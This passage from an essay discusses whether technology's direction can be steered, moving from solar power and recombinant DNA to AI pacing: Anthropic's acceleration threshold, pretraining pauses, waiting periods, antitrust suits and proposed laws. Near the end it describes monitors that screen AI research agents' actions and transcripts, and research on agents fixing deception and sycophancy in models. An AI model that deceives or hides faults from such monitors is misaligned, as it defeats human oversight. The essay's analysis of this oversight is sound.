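A temporary policy can therefore change a technology's direction permanently, and each year of delay makes the policy more expensive. When clean and dirty energy are only weak substitutes, the model's temporary subsidy still redirects inventors but doesn't prevent an environmental disaster, because a growing economy keeps using more of both.

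Cars and solar power offer fairly good evidence that a technology's direction can be chosen. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) found that car companies facing higher fuel prices patented more clean technology and less dirty technology, though companies tended to stay with whichever kind they already knew. Governments paid for early solar research, then guaranteed high prices to people who installed panels. The price of electricity from new solar plants fell by 89% between 2009 and 2019, according to Max Roser's *Why did renewables become so cheap so fast?* (2020). Solar is now cheap enough to spread in many places on price alone. This is about as close to a lasting redirection as recent history offers, but it took decades, and the world still burns enormous amounts of fossil fuel.

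Acemoglu applied the idea to AI in *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2020), written with Pascual Restrepo. The paper argues that companies put too much effort into replacing workers and too little into giving them new things to do. Changing taxes is one way to shift that balance, because the United States taxes wages much more heavily than equipment and software.

How well the lesson applies to AI depends on whether the safer kind is a good substitute for the riskier kind. Solar panels and coal plants produce the same electricity, but Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil would say that an AI assistant is a different product from an AI that does the whole job, because an employer still has to pay a person to use the assistant. If they are right, everyone would switch back to the riskier kind once a temporary subsidy for assistants ended. The prospects look better for safety features that customers barely notice,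 such as resistance to hijacking, because a safe agent that does the same work is a close substitute for an unsafe one.

### Technologies people held back

Outright restraint is more common than the determinists suggest. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, listed technologies that people have slowed or avoided despite an incentive to pursue them. They include nuclear power, gene drives (which spread an engineered gene through a wild population), geoengineering, human cloning and human genetic modification. AI Impacts later studied several cases in detail, among them geoengineering and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

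The best-known example of choosing a technology's direction comes from biology. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading researchers asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different species, and laboratories complied. The following February, about 140 people at a meeting in Asilomar, California, replaced the halt with safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. The American government issued its own rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the next few years, as the feared accidents did not happen.

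The halt delayed the field by well under a year, but scientists used the time to agree on containment, and some bred a strain of bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. Conditions were unusually favourable, because a small profession that depended on public grants could police itself and there was hardly any biotechnology industry to object.

The restraint on cloning people has lasted much longer. Scientists cloned a sheep, Dolly, in 1996, and thirty years later nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human. Many countries ban human cloning, and those without bans have not rushed to do it either. But a cloned baby would give a country no military or commercial edge, and most people find the idea repellent, so this case is weak evidence that restraint would hold for a technology that rivals badly want.

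Biological weapons are a harder test. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning them and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, which supports Dafoe's view of competition. But most countries never built such weapons, and those that did had reason to doubt their military value.

| Case | What the restraint achieved | Why it held or failed |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A delay of months, and lasting habits of containment | Few researchers, public funding, little money at stake |
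| Human cloning | A delay of thirty years so far | Little advantage to anyone, strong disgust |
| Biological weapons | Fewer countries with weapons, but a huge secret programme | Cheating was hard to detect |
| German nuclear power | A lasting change in one country's energy supply | Other fuels could replace it, at a cost in lives |
| Solar power | A lasting change in what inventors work on | A substitute that became cheaper |

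None of these cases refutes Bostrom's conjecture, since somebody may still clone a person in 2100. But a thirty-year delay is still valuable because it gives people time to prepare. However, restraint lasted where the technology offered little or where people could get the same benefit another way. AI that does research offers a great deal, and nobody has another way to get the same benefit.

### Changing the order

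People who can't prevent an invention may still influence what is invented before it. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This is compatible with the completion conjecture, which he published years later, because changing the order in which technologies are invented doesn't change which ones are eventually invented.

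Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in ten years and the protection against it in fourteen, and each year in between carries a 2% risk of catastrophe. The total risk over the four-year gap is about 8%. Delaying both by a year changes neither the gap nor the risk. Delaying the dangerous technology by one year and bringing the protection forward by two shrinks the gap to one year and the risk to 2%.

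In *Differential technology development* (2022), Jonas Sandbrink, Hamish Hobbs and colleagues turned this into a principle for people who fund and regulate research. It covers technologies that make a risky technology safer, technologies that defend against it, and low-risk substitutes such as wind and solar power. Dafoe is a co-author, so a person can evidently believe that competition fixes the broad path and still think the timing is worth working on.

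The programmer Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, offers a version for people who like technology and distrust central control. *My techno-optimism* (2023) recommends building things that favour defenders, such as clean indoor air, secure software and better tools for judging whether information is true. Buterin calls this "d/acc", for defensive acceleration, and anyone can start on it without an authority's approval. He later came to think that defence might not be enough by itself, and in a January 2025 follow-up he suggested that governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency.

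The principle of differential development requires people to tell in advance which technologies are protective. This is easy for air filters, but an AI that finds software flaws helps whichever side uses it first, so who gets access first matters more than the invention itself. Giving defenders access a few months early is a form of differential development that requires only control over who receives the model, not foresight about distant inventions.

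### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

AI companies have set some checks on themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company describes as voluntary, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" due to AI. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which put the company close to that threshold. On November 6, 2026, Cotra concluded from the estimate and the policy that Anthropic had already crossed it.

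The definition leaves room for argument. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the policy requires the pace of progress to double relative to a baseline that includes the fastest long stretch Anthropic achieved without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that AI accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must look likely. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not met the definition by mid-July, though METR considered it plausible that it had.

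Four days after Cotra's post, Anthropic told investors that it met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A document dated the day before still stated that its newest model alone did not meet the threshold. Relying on a forecast is a sensible answer to Collingridge's dilemma, because a check that waits for benchmark results would always come late. The company admitted in the same series of filings that it had previously noticed an acceleration only after it happened. But outsiders can't examine the forecast because, as Zinner notes, Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects.

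Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to slow down. The policy calls for recording critical development work, using AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by staff and other AI systems, and more ambitious security research. It also includes stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone. The threshold worked tolerably well as a warning, since it led to a public statement within days of the outside evidence.

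### Six weeks and fourteen days

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. According to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had already disagreed.

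In a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first, but he wants to steer it and slow it down at the same time. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment.

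Lifland (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the six-week pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. The delay is so short because staff and AI agents keep running experiments during the pause, and the next training run starts with whatever they have found. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just reached a natural gap between training runs. Another replied that an insider would probably expose a fake pause.

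The delay is two or three days, but its value also depends on how Anthropic uses the six weeks. If Anthropic uses them to make its next model much harder to steal, the protection will be in place before the model exists. This would be a small example of differential development, and it would help even if the model arrived on the original date.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research. Amodei suggests that a law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The table gives the delays that Lifland calculated and those in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which uses the same group's forecasting model.

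| Waiting period after each new model | Delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to AI that does nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The waits add up because each new model starts helping researchers later, but in the meantime they use the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and Gould and Bostock point out that these proposals would not provide that much time. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, gaining one year would require waiting nearly six months after every model.

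Critics' reactions depended on how close they think the danger is. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, reports that Amodei told CNBC a company able to drive at 200 miles an hour might choose to go at 90. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, pictures a car in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and thinks the 14-day offer is like slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

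Competition limits how much one company can slow down. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A four-month delay would fit within the lead over China, but a two-year delay would not unless China also slowed down. This is the best argument for Lifland's view that making the risk very small will probably take an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, then negotiate, and resume slowly if China did not agree.

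Anthropic sold shares to the public in November and now has stockholders who expect a profit, which gives it a reason not to slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes its prospectus to mean that it will not limit the pace of frontier AI development alone, and that its business depends on AI improving AI. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that an industry can't be relied on to restrain itself, and that outside monitors have little power unless a government can punish what they find. The six-week delay shows that a company will voluntarily accept some disadvantage, but not that it would accept one large enough to lose the race.

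Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose redirecting chips to other work instead of idling them. In their illustration, a company that now uses 66% of its computing power to make models more capable would cut that share to 20% and use 51% to serve customers. Companies would log every job their chips run, and auditors would check the logs. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is not robust enough against a company determined to cheat, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. The plan would cost a company less revenue than a shutdown, which makes it easier to accept.

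### Courts and governments

Companies that try to slow down together face a legal obstacle. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, alleging that their leaders' support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks. Most antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. Whatever happens to the suit, it makes it riskier for competitors to exchange the promises they would need to stop racing. A law that bound them all would avoid the problem, because obeying the same law is not conspiracy.

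Amodei's proposed law would require risk assessments, independent testing and resident evaluators with roughly an employee's access. It would also let the government block a model, even one that a company uses only internally. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that states should remain free to go further and that companies should stay liable for the harm they cause. He objects more to the strategy behind the proposal, under which Anthropic stays at the front so that others copy its safety practices. He argues that a leader also pulls its rivals towards superintelligence, and that spreading its practices doesn't justify this if even the best current ones are inadequate.

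Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. It has not become law. A November article in Reason objected that the ban would criminalise AI that people already use. The bill faces Collingridge's dilemma, because a definition broad enough to cover a dangerous system before it exists will also cover harmless ones, and a narrower one may come into force too late.

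The Trump administration has sent mixed signals about regulating AI. In September, according to the Associated Press, the president called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying he didn't mind guardrails, and two weeks later Bloomberg reported that he had told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Yet in June, Parekh recounts, his government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days. Amodei also credits the White House with an accord that recommends outside evaluators across the industry, and with a hotline to China for reporting incidents. A government that can withdraw a product within days can affect the pace of AI. But it has not adopted a lasting policy for doing so, and taking models off the market for twenty days changes little about what companies build next.

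### Whether safety research keeps up

How companies divide their resources shows their direction more directly than their essays do. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research compute between July 13 and 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. AI-driven research used about 12%. One week is a small sample, and Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less computing power than training frontier models, as IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports. Still, because the share is low, Anthropic could double it to 12% by moving only about 6% of its research compute from other work.

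Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company would expect such figures to shift under an industry agreement to slow down. Some shift may have begun without one, since one reader took Amodei's second essay to mean that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

Part of the safety work is monitoring the AI agents that now do much of the research. One monitor checks actions before they happen. In August it examined over a billion actions and blocked about one in 47,000, IT之家 reports. Another checks finished work and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, about 50 of which reach a human reviewer. People can't read much more than that, so the quality of oversight depends almost entirely on how well AI systems select what to show them.

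AI might also speed up safety research, which would do more than any realistic change in budgets. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten faults in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is a strong result for problems that people have already defined and can measure, but it doesn't show whether the agents would notice a fault that nobody had described, or one that a far more capable model was hiding.

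Models have done worse at choosing what to work on. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to pick the better safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with expert judgement 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models. Two scored near chance and one below it, although all three came from a period of rapid gains on other benchmarks.

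If AI speeds up capabilities research more than safety research, a dangerous capability can arrive before the method for controlling it, even if the method would otherwise have come first. Suppose that at the old pace the capability was four years away and the method three. If AI doubles the speed of capabilities research but makes safety research only 1.3 times as fast, the capability arrives in two years and the method in about 2.3, almost four months later.
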